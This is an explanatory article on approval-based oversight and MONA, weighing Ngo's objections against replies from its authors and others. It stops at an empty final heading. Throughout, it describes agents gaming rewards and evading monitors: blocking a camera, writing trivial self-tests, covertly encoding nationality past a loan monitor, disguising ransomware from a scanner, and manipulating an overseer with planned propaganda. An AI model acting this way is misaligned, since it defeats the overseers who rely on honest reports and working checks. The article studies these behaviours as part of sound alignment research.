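# Critiques of approval-based oversight for long-horizon AI agents

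## How approval-based oversight works and what it claims

Approval-based oversight is a family of methods for training AI agents, systems that carry out a task by taking many actions in sequence, such as writing and testing software or operating a computer. An overseer, who may be a person, a group or another AI model, scores each step by how good it seems, without waiting to see what it leads to. The agent learns from this score, called approval, for each step separately and not from how the whole task turned out. Supporters think this can keep agents from learning harmful long plans, even ones that no human would recognise as harmful. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), presents the best-developed version, which combines short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer.

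### How later rewards shape earlier steps

Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and the training process adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In outcome-based training, a reward that arrives late in the task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. At step $i$ the training process aims for the action

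$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's situation, $r(s_i,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ there, and $T$ is the last step of the task. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that might happen afterwards if the agent keeps following its policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 1 three steps away adds about 0.73 to the value of the current action. The expected sum of future rewards from a given situation is called the value function, and it gives reinforcement learning much of its power. Training carries later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them, so nobody has to tell the agent that an early action is useful despite its low immediate reward.

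Problems arise when the rewards don't match what the designers want. In Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments in the MONA paper, an agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. However, the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then drop both boxes in undetected. Blocking the camera earns no reward in itself and takes extra steps, but an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties can't exceed 0.5, while the extra box earns 1. Outcome-based training therefore favours blocking the camera whenever the agent can do so.

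Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacks, in which one undesired action scores well on its own, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, from multi-step ones. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps, each necessary for the high return but not sufficient alone, as with the blocked camera and the second box.

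They consider multi-step reward hacking much harder to catch than the single-step kind. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen before. The usual remedy, changing the reward, only works if someone notices the bad behaviour.

Scoring every step does not by itself remove the problem. Developers have adopted step-level scores largely for efficiency. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end carries less information about each step as tasks lengthen, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes how such a reward can reinforce faulty steps that happened to precede a correct answer. But if training still maximises the total of the step scores, the agent still has an incentive to prepare for later steps. *Agentic In-Context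 Learning* (2026) states formally that the best behaviour under such training depends on cumulative values and is not determined by isolated step scores. An agent then does best by following a process that both looks good and sets up high scores later. MONA restricts both where a step's score comes from and how far back the training process passes it, which are separate design choices.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

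In *Approval directed agents* (2014), alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a precursor to approval-based oversight. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to give an actual rating because Arthur relies on these predictions.

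Christiano accepted that this limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to what the weaker of Arthur and Hugh can manage. When playing chess, for example, Arthur would make moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may differ from moves that are good. Christiano proposed strengthening Hugh, who could have hours to consider a choice that Arthur makes in an instant, or judge very small choices, such as which line of a chess game to explore next. Hugh could also have computers and assistants, and in time Arthur could help oversee its own successor. Christiano also let Hugh use "the benefit of hindsight", which is in tension with the later form of the proposal, whose central rule is to keep real outcomes out of the score.

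He left three large worries open. The agent might be useful only with an extremely powerful overseer, examples might not be enough to define approval, and an intelligent agent might need its own internal goals to predict what Hugh would approve of. He thought the last worry was probably the most important to follow up.

Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, turned a related idea into a programme for building AI systems. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes process-based systems, which people build from understandable subtasks while supervising the reasoning in each, from outcome-based systems, which people optimise end to end on final results. For example, an outcome-based AI adviser for business decisions learns from returns and comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight, whereas a process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human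 supervisor, after a thorough check with AI tools, judges good in advance. Ought compared the process-based approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, even though they had not seen earlier copies succeed.

Ought preferred supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes for two reasons. First, outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions are hard or impossible to get. Second, a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measure if gaming it is easier than doing the work. Ought granted that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and expected strong pressure to use such training.

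David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in June 2025 that some people had once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does. The phrase later came to mean any step-level feedback, usually with training that still maximises the sum of rewards. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, has traced the idea to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who worked on process-based feedback. He has described the paper's purpose as stating the idea rigorously, distinguishing it from related ideas and testing it. Farquhar and colleagues released the paper in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

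### The MONA objective

MONA drops the sum over future steps and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \; r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a), \qquad r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The term $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, which the task gives for this step alone. It is often zero for intermediate steps. The term $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, one score may cover both. The formula includes nothing from step $i+1$ onwards, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. The optimization is called myopic because the training process adjusts each step using only that step's score. This requires only a small change to the learning algorithms that developers use for language models. After the agent finishes a task, the training code splits the record into single steps, adds the approval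 to each step's reward, and performs the usual update as if each step were a complete task.

The agent can still learn to take actions that bring benefits later. The *MONA* blog post, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, distinguishes "foresight-via-optimization", which the training process discovers by passing rewards back to earlier steps, from "foresight-via-reward", which the overseer supplies by scoring useful preparation highly. MONA keeps only foresight-via-reward, so the agent may learn long plans, provided each step makes sense to the overseer at the time.

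An overseer may put extensive work into judging a proposed step. The agent can explain the step, a language model can assess it, and in principle a research team could spend thousands of hours studying its likely consequences. But the approval must not depend on observing what the action caused, because then the results of a successful hack would count in its favour.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that learns to make money by operating a computer and discovers that it can do this by sending ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches it. Suppose the developers use outcome-based training and penalize the agent for each alarm. An agent that compresses the malicious code so that the scanner misses it will get more reward, so training reinforces the compression. Under MONA, compression brings no extra reward, even if the overseer has never thought about it, because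 compressed code looks no better to the overseer than uncompressed code.

The claim that overseers need not detect a hack rests on cases like this one. It still requires that the hack's preparatory steps not look better to the overseer than honest work. Lindner told Filan he is optimistic because such steps usually look strange for the task, and a puzzled overseer has no reason to score them highly.

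Theorem 3.1 in the paper also formalises the claim using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points represent the quantities the agent is trained to maximise. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to one of those quantities. Under outcome-based training, every later reward is such a quantity, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state its action directly affects and the two parts of that action's own score. The action can still affect later rewards, but the agent is not trained to maximise them when choosing that action.

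The paper acknowledges that the agent still gains by influencing the current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

The proof takes only a few lines because it relies almost entirely on the diagram, which has no arrow from later states to the present approval. If an overseer's scores do depend on those states, the diagram is wrong and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also describes only which behaviour the training objective incentivises, not what a trained network will do.

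### Three test environments

In their main comparisons, the researchers gave both methods the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards reached earlier steps, to isolate the effect of the shorter horizon. Two of the three environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and last only two steps.

In the test-driven coding task, the agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, then writes code and earns a reward for passing its own tests. Another copy of the model grades each test for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether the tests cover the problem. After roughly 500 steps of outcome-based training, the agent exploited this gap on a sorting problem. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, outcome-trained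 agents reached high observed scores while their code did badly on held-out tests. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but clearly better on the held-out ones.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the method, and Filan pressed Lindner to explain it. If the grader scores only correctness, ten trivial tests should get the same reward as ten thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage the trivial ones. Lindner answered that the grader probably scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher despite its instructions, and that a human overseer would too. He also expected that the model would tend not to write trivial tests even at the start of training. Both methods used the same grader, so the comparison still holds. But MONA's good tests seem to depend on an overseer with at least a slight preference for comprehensive tests, or on an agent that already tends to avoid trivial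 ones.

The loan task models an agent that evades a monitor. The agent summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. It receives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it in 70% of cases. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore be right about 70% of the time, for an average reward of about 0.4.

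Outcome-trained agents scored well above that, close to perfect, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, these agents' performance collapsed, which showed that nationality was driving their decisions. MONA agents stayed near the 70% ceiling, and the swap made no difference to them. These results come from five seeds. One further experiment accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but outcome-based training still led it to pass the information on covertly, so the monitor's penalty evidently did little to shape the behaviour. MONA's protection disappeared in a variant that computed approval from outcomes.

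Camera Dropbox is a simpler environment but allows much longer sequences. The researchers varied the number of future steps that training takes into account, from one to the full 50. With a horizon of one and accurate approval, the agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task. This fits the proposal, which relies on myopia for safety and on approval for competence.

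Another test started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time, and MONA training removed this behavior. This rules out the explanation that MONA agents avoid the hack merely because they never discover it. However, the accurate approval came from the value function of a policy that already solved the task as intended, and no real overseer has such a value function.

These are small tests of a principle on a model that is now old. The team had to prompt the coding agent to be a "bad programmer" because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because outcome-based training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a real coding agent this way, and that realistic demonstrations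 were the main thing the project had hoped for but not achieved. The experiments do show that, with identical feedback, passing rewards back across even two steps can produce a hack that one-step training avoids.

### What the proponents concede

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks. In the coding task, an agent can use the second step to write a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. This sometimes happened, and a penalty on long programs, rather than MONA, limited it. They argue that such hacks are easier to find and do less damage, provided that designers keep each step small enough to evaluate. Lindner's rule of thumb is to use the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how short that step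 is for very capable systems.

MONA will usually lower observed performance, almost by definition, because it does not maximise the observed return. This is a real loss when the reward was accurate and the best strategy was one that no overseer would have foreseen, such as the Go program AlphaGo's surprising Move 37 against Lee Sedol. The MONA paper does not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but for later ones whose strategies people may be unable to check, and for special cases in which developers cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures.

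The method also comes with no guarantees. Each step toward a multi-step hack might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have picked up goals that its training never rewarded, and take a single action that commits it to pursuing them in later steps. A longer horizon usually brings a higher return, but not always. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

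Critics expand on these concessions and add to them, raising five main objections. First, if the overseer's forecasts are accurate, rewarding the agent for them amounts to optimising outcomes. Second, if the forecasts are inaccurate, everything depends on the overseer's competence and values, so the alignment problem has only moved to the overseer. Third, an overseer cannot sensibly approve a plan it does not understand, and the plans that make advanced agents valuable may be ones it does not understand. Fourth, developers who want useful scores will let real results influence them, intentionally or not, and this will bring back the incentive to hack. Fifth, an agent limited to what its overseer can approve may be too weak to compete with agents that are not.

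## Whether accurate approval is outcome optimization under another name

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the first of these objections in "Arguments against myopic training" (2020), a post that Farquhar and colleagues cite as questioning the value of myopic optimization. Ngo wrote it before MONA existed, about myopic training in general, where any foresight has to come from the overseer's score for each step. He calls this score the approval function, $M(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

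Ngo first argued that relying on prediction makes training on approval harder. The developer has to know in advance why each action is good, whereas training on outcomes only requires recognising a good result when it arrives. A simple program could check whether AlphaGo had won, but Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if someone had first needed to understand the advantages of each move. He granted that the difference is smaller for plans that last for years, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback, so any method needs some prediction.

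Ngo could not find a clear gain in safety to justify such a drawback. In his view, an overseer who can train a competitive agent by approval is already evaluating outcomes, but doing so earlier.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo showed that for any approval function there is an ordinary reward function with the same best policy. The proof rearranges a standard equation of reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. This total is the immediate reward plus the discounted best total available from whatever situation $s'$ comes next:

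$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Reinforcement learning usually starts with the reward $r$ and looks for $Q$. Someone who starts with $Q$ can recover the reward instead:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Ngo treats the approval function as if it were $Q$:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

His version uses the situation that actually follows, while the previous formula averages over all the situations that might follow. Averaging his reward the same way gives the previous formula with $M$ in place of $Q$, so the two agree.

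We can check that $M$ is the $Q$-function of the new reward by working backwards from the end of a task. Nothing follows the last step, so $R$ equals $M$ there. One step earlier, an action's expected return is $R$ plus $\gamma$ times the highest approval available at the last step. $R$ already subtracts that second term, so the sum is $M$. The same cancellation happens at every earlier step. An agent that maximises the total of $R$ over the whole task therefore picks the most approved action in each situation, just as a myopic agent does.

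A numerical example shows what the conversion does. Suppose a research agent can file its data in the usual format, which the overseer scores 6, or in a format that the overseer's checking software can't read, which the overseer scores 5. If the agent uses the usual format, the best available next step will score 2. If it uses the unreadable format, the overseer can't check anything and will give the next step 10. The task then ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

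A myopic agent compares an approval score of 6 for the usual format with 5 for the unreadable one and uses the usual format. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of its approval scores compares $6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 7.8$ with $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$ and makes its data unreadable. Under Ngo's converted reward, the usual format earns $6 - 1.8 = 4.2$ at the first step and a discounted 1.8 at the second, for a total of 6. The unreadable format earns $5 - 9 = -4$ and then a discounted 9, for a total of 5, so the long-sighted agent returns to the usual format.

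The conversion works by charging the agent in advance for any later approval that a step makes available. Writing $V_t$ for the highest approval on offer at step $t$, the converted rewards over a whole task add up to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R_t = V_0 - \sum_t \gamma^t\left(V_t - M(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The starting situation fixes $V_0$, so the agent can only do better by choosing actions closer to the best-approved one at each step. It gains nothing by reaching situations in which the overseer is generous. MONA removes the same incentive by cutting off the horizon. The conversion identifies one carefully constructed reward that is as safe as the approval it came from, so taken alone it gives no reason to think approval is as dangerous as an ordinary outcome reward.

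The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a similar difficulty in the discussion of the post. If every action gets a random score and the agent always picks the highest-scoring one, the conversion supplies a reward that the agent maximises, but nobody would expect an agent choosing at random to seek power. Turner argued that although most reward functions may well have optimal policies that seek power, and every policy is optimal for some reward function, most policies don't seek power. An argument about approval therefore has to use facts about how overseers score actions.

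The discussion also showed that the conversion works only if the reward can depend on actions as well as results. If two actions lead to the same situation and the overseer approves of only one, a reward based only on results cannot reproduce that preference. For example, an overseer might want an agent to ask before deleting a file even when the answer would certainly be yes.

Ngo noted that the reward can be hard to compute when there are too many possible actions to find the maximum. He also accepted that the simple conversion makes training worse, because the agent has to work out again which steps deserve credit. He saw a benefit only if the overseer used later rewards to correct earlier misjudgements, for instance by judging a speech after hearing the audience's reaction.

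### When one-step training finds the same policy

A theorem in the MONA paper gives the critics firmer ground. Farquhar and colleagues ask what happens when approval is as good a forecast of the measured reward as anyone could make. Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value function, the highest total of measured rewards that any policy can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. They define ideal approval as the expected optimal value of the situation that follows the action:

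$$r^A(s_i,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{i+1})\right]$$

Theorem C.3 is that one-step training on this approval finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward over the whole task. The proof is short. A MONA agent maximises the immediate reward plus approval, which is now

$$r(s_i,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{i+1})\right] = Q^*(s_i,a)$$

So in every situation the agent takes the action with the highest optimal $Q$-value, and the expression above then equals $V^*(s_i)$. The same holds at the next step, which lets one substitute for the value on the right again and again:

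$$V^*(s_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma V^*(s_2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V^*(s_3)\right] = \dots$$

At the end of the task, no future value remains, only the sum of the rewards that the agent expects to collect. This sum equals the highest total that any policy could expect, which is also the total that full reinforcement learning reaches if it works perfectly.

Farquhar and colleagues present the theorem as an existence proof that looking only one step ahead need not reduce performance if approval is good enough. To a critic, the same result means that perfect approval of this kind gives no protection. Although training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the overseer has already counted those rewards when scoring the earlier steps.

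In Camera Dropbox, for instance, the optimal policy for the measured reward is to block the camera and drop both boxes into the hole. An overseer who used the ideal approval of Theorem C.3 would score blocking the camera highly, and the one-step agent would learn to do it. The accurate approval used in the experiment was a different forecast, taken from an honest policy's value function, and it gave a higher score to leaving the camera unblocked.

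### Accurate about what?

In a simple example, an agent must choose between acting honestly, which has an observed return of 1 and a true worth of 1, and tampering, which has an observed return of 2 and a true worth of 0. Neither earns anything at the first step, so the difference comes entirely from later rewards, which are left undiscounted for simplicity. The agent's choice depends on which score it learns from.

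| Training signal | Score for honest action | Score for tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based training on observed return | 1 | 2 | Tampering |
| Approval that accurately forecasts observed return | 1 | 2 | Tampering |
| Approval that accurately forecasts true worth | 1 | 0 | Honest action |
| Approval from an overseer who sees no use in tampering | 1 | 0 | Honest action |

"Accurate approval" can mean that the overseer correctly predicts the measured reward (the second row) or true worth (the third), and these lead to opposite choices. Accurate approval amounts to the outcome-based training that developers actually use only in the first sense, which is the one Theorem C.3 assumes. Approval that correctly predicts true worth is also equivalent to outcome optimization, but with a reward that nobody has managed to write down. If developers had that reward, outcome-based training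 would be safe too, and they would have no reason to use approval.

The case for MONA rests mainly on the fourth row, since seeing no use in tampering is a much weaker requirement than knowing the true worth of everything an agent might do. But an overseer who relies on seeing the use of an action can also reject a better strategy. If tampering were replaced with an unfamiliar strategy whose observed return and true worth were both 2, the first three signals would rank it above the honest action, while an overseer who saw no use in it would still favour the honest action.

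Even an accurate forecast of observed return leads to tampering only if the overseer expects the agent to follow it up and collect the reward, which is how tampering yields a return of 2. If the overseer instead asks how the task would go if an honest agent finished it, tampering may look like a wasted step. Theorem C.3 excludes this case by assuming that the best possible policy for the measured reward takes over after each action.

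Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result for approval that comes from the value function of an expert's policy, which need not be optimal (Theorem C.4). The MONA agent picks the best single step on the assumption that the expert carries on afterwards, and it does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. They describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, compared with a zero-step improvement for plain imitation. If the expert is honest, the agent gets no credit for preparing a hack that only a dishonest successor would complete. This protection weakens if developers keep replacing the expert with the newly trained agent, because repeated one-step improvement is a standard way to reach an optimal policy.

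An overseer could also end up in the second row by accident. In an example from the MONA paper, the overseer of the loan task hands the forecasting to a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will do. Some traders notice that the agent's summary secretly encodes the applicant's nationality. They correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to mention the trick. The overseer uses their forecast as its approval, which trains the agent to keep encoding nationality. The traders' bets depended only on observed return, which was not what the designers cared about.

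### Berry picking and power

Ngo's second argument concerns convergent instrumental subgoals, intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Many alignment researchers worry that outcome-based training will teach agents to pursue them. In the discussion of his post, Ngo imagined an agent that earns points for collecting berries. It has reason to acquire land, money and influence, since all of these lead to more berries. Ngo argued that the agent would learn the same subgoals from an overseer who approved of actions to the extent that they seemed likely to lead to more berries, as long as the overseer's predictions were right.

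Ngo argued that an overseer who wants a competent agent has to predict which actions lead to good results, so useful steps toward power will score well. Most approval functions may not reward gaining power, as with Turner's random scores, but Ngo thought this beside the point. Those functions are of little use if none of them produces the behaviour people want.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, replied to the post years before that paper and accepted much of its argument. He agreed that having to give approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. He also agreed that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, at least when there are few possible actions, and that one-step training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead.

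But he denied that these points defeat the case for approval, mainly because small errors in approval seemed to him much less likely to encourage catastrophe than small errors in reward. He also saw no purpose in converting approval scores into rewards. Someone who has the scores already knows how much credit each step deserves and can train the agent directly on a fixed target. Converting them discards this information and makes the agent rediscover it.

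In the berry example, Shah said that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove, however many berries the takeover might bring. Ngo replied that a reward function can penalise an unauthorised power grab just as well if its designers are equally able to notice one. Turner thought this was probably the crux of his disagreement with Ngo.

For power-seeking that the overseer notices, Ngo's reply seems right, since either method can discourage it. The methods differ when the overseer does not notice. Suppose the agent quietly takes control of a neighbour's irrigation system and harvests more berries as a result. Outcome-based training reinforces the theft because the harvest is larger. Approval reinforces it only if the steps leading up to it look useful to the overseer. Approval can still teach an agent to gather resources, for example by openly buying more land,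 but only in ways whose purpose the overseer can see. Ngo assumes that the overseer is equally able to notice power-seeking under both methods, which leaves out the cases that MONA was later designed for.

Turner added that a dangerous policy would need many separate approval judgements to fit together. Ngo disagreed that they were separate in any useful sense, because the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to the desired result. A consistent mistake in assessing this would affect all the judgements.

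Ngo and Shah's underlying disagreement was about what approval is. Ngo expected an overseer to predict an action's results and judge how good they are, in which case it would be easier to wait and look at the real results. Shah thought that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb and only sometimes calculate consequences. He noted that most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by adding up outcomes. Approval based on such rules would not be a forecast of return, and neither version of the equivalence would describe it well.

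Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to keep the overseer smarter than the agent through amplification, which strengthens the overseer with AI assistance. Ngo had also mostly assumed an overseer smarter than the agent, and both thought the answer depended on how such an overseer would reach its judgements in practice.

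### Training on one step and thinking one step ahead

Ngo argued that an agent trained one step at a time can still think many steps ahead, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes this. For example, a chess teacher might score each of a student's moves immediately, using a strong program's evaluation of the resulting position, and never tell the student who won. The student would still do best by looking many moves ahead, because that is how to find moves that score highly.

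Ngo illustrates this with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$. One agent learns from the ordinary reward, and another learns from scores equal to the optimal $Q$-values of that reward. In the limit, both learn the same estimates. If planning helps the first agent find situations with high reward, it also helps the second work out which action has the highest score. So one-step training may produce a capable long-range planner, which could perhaps use that ability to pursue its own aims.

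This is evidence against the idea that myopic training will by itself produce a short-sighted mind. It is a weaker objection to MONA, whose proponents claim only that training gives no reward for setting up later hacks. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent might know how to carry out a hidden hack and still not learn to do so. The people in the discussion sometimes confused the two ideas. Turner realised partway through that he had been talking about how an agent thinks while Ngo was talking about how developers train it.

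The worry predates Ngo's post. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about Christiano's approval-directed agents. One is that such an agent is still maximising something, so it might try to trick the overseer into giving it a high rating. Another, a stronger version of Christiano's own worry about internal goals, is that such goals could eventually take control of the agent's behaviour.

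IssaRice understands one of Christiano's replies to be that approval should also be used inside the agent. The overseer would then have to approve of how the agent looks for an action, and would not approve of a search for errors in the ratings. Another reply, as IssaRice understands it, is that the agent searches over single actions, so it can reach a harmful result only through a chain of actions that each get high approval. IssaRice points out that this depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats an instruction as broad as helping the overseer stay in control as a single action. If actions are that large, the agent can do a good deal of planning within one step, where no limit on the training horizon would restrict it.

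Ngo concluded that nobody had specified short-sighted thinking well enough to say which training would produce it, and that long-horizon training might produce it just as well. Anyone who wants the agent's own reasoning to be short-sighted therefore still has to specify what that means and show which training would produce it.

### Manipulating an overseer who looks ahead

Ngo's most distinctive argument is that the overseer's foresight could make manipulation possible. He imagines an agent that learns to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time. The overseer limits it to single paragraphs because a paragraph seems too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. The overseer reads the propaganda in the predicted text, is slightly swayed, and gives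 the first paragraph a higher score. Training then reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the overseer.

Ngo doubts that the overseer could predict that propaganda will appear without working out its content, because the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, and the overseer would need to analyse it to find out. If the overseer can't predict the text in that much detail, the agent can't earn approval for manipulation or for other plans that depend on fine detail. Ngo's example is building a rocket, where the overseer has to see why particular nuts and bolts matter months before anyone uses them. He thinks engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so foresight good enough for the rocket would also be good enough to reproduce the propaganda.

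Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered a counterexample in which nobody judges the agent's output. In imitative amplification, a human overseer answers a question with access to copies of the current model, and developers then train the model to give the same answer. The model's score depends only on how close its answer is to the overseer's. The overseer may think hard about the long-term effects of their own answer, but never reads the model's answer or estimates what it would achieve. A manipulative answer therefore cannot influence the overseer, and it scores badly because it differs from what the overseer wrote.

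In the two-action example, suppose the overseer would take the honest action. Imitation then gives that action a perfect score and tampering a poor one, regardless of their observed or predicted returns. Ngo's definition of an approval function covers this case, since one can treat closeness to the overseer as a form of approval, and his conversion still applies. The argument about manipulation fails here, however, because it requires an overseer who evaluates the agent's future behaviour.

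Hubinger thought that such a model could also compete on long tasks. Repeated amplification is supposed to approach HCH, an idealised reasoner made up of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. A model that matches HCH makes long-term decisions as well as HCH does, even though its training objective doesn't include long-term consequences. Hubinger stressed that this guarantee no longer holds if the overseer starts scoring the model's outputs, because the process might no longer approach HCH.

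Ngo called this a reasonable point and added a note to his post. He did not expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods, so the point did not change his overall conclusion. He also asked why training would select a model that tries to imitate HCH in pursuing a goal over one that simply pursues the goal. In the same exchange, Abram Demski argued that a one-step imitation of a long-range planner is hardly myopic in any useful sense. Hubinger accepted that the training looks the same from outside, but thought the two models would differ internally. In his view, an imitator would copy even the odd habits of its target, whereas a model trying to minimise its errors across many tasks might give simpler answers to make its later work easier.

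*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, describes the ideal version as an agent that never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. It also warns that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. Demski's comments suggest that the kind of imperfection matters. He thought the result might be acceptable if the errors in HCH's answers were unrelated to each other. But a mistaken belief about human values that spread from one copy's answer to many others could be as harmful as a badly specified reward.

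Hubinger's example shows that one-step training can draw on long-range foresight without the overseer forecasting what the agent will do. It is less clear whether this helps ordinary approval, because MONA's overseer does look at the agent's proposed step and estimate its usefulness, which is the situation Ngo's novel describes.

### How much inaccuracy the equivalence survives

No overseer predicts observed return perfectly, so Theorem C.3 never holds exactly in practice, but that alone does not answer the objection. If the combined score for every action is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimal $Q$-value for the measured reward, each choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The worst case occurs when the overseer overrates the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best one by $\varepsilon$. Over a task of $T$ steps, the agent's expected observed return is therefore at most $2\varepsilon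 T$ below the best possible.

In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who forecasts the measured reward almost perfectly would still lead the agent to block the camera and drop both boxes wherever the layout allows this hack. If the forecasts were never wrong by more than 0.005, the agent could lose at most 0.5 over the 50 steps. The hack returns at least 1.5 after all step penalties, so the agent would still get at least 1. An honest episode returns at most 0.99, so the agent could get that return only through the hack.

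In the two-action example, tampering leads by 1, so the agent still tampers if each score is wrong by less than 0.5. Approval protects the designers only when the overseer substantially underestimates the observed return of tampering. But the overseer's errors need not be uniform. An overseer can predict the value of ordinary useful steps well without knowing that blocking a camera would increase the observed return. Such an overseer could train a capable agent without training it to tamper.

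The answer then depends on whether overseers will be wrong in this selective way. Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of approval in Camera Dropbox by adding random noise to the honest policy's value function. One-step agents behaved as intended more consistently when the forecast was better. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a longer horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. This is encouraging about poor forecasts, but noise affects the scores of honest and tampering steps alike. Ngo is concerned about an overseer whose forecasts improve until they include the reward from tampering, and adding noise to an honest forecast doesn't test that.

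Ngo uses the rocket example to argue that selective error will not last, since an overseer skilled enough to see the value of the bolts will also see what the hack would achieve. But an overseer can see what a step would achieve without approving of it. A sensible overseer who understands that the agent is about to disable a sensor and collect an undeserved reward will score the step by its true worth, not by the reward it would bring. The danger comes from an overseer who, like the traders in the loan example, correctly senses that a step will lead to high scores but doesn't understand why.

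The rocket example also depends on the overseer having to predict the need for each bolt unaided. In MONA, the agent can explain its step before the overseer scores it, and following an engineer's explanation is usually easier than designing the rocket. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because they give the agent a chance to persuade the overseer. This is a real weakness, but it does not make MONA equivalent to outcome-based training.

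Optimizing for approval is therefore equivalent to optimizing for outcomes when overseers' scores closely track the measured reward, hacks included, but not when overseers withhold credit from steps whose benefit they can't explain. Developers have some control over which kind of overseer they get. If they judge overseers by how well approval predicts the final reward, they will select for the first kind. Asking overseers to score only the benefits they can explain makes the second kind more likely, though these overseers will also reject some good steps that no one can yet explain.

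## Whether the scheme moves the alignment problem into the overseer

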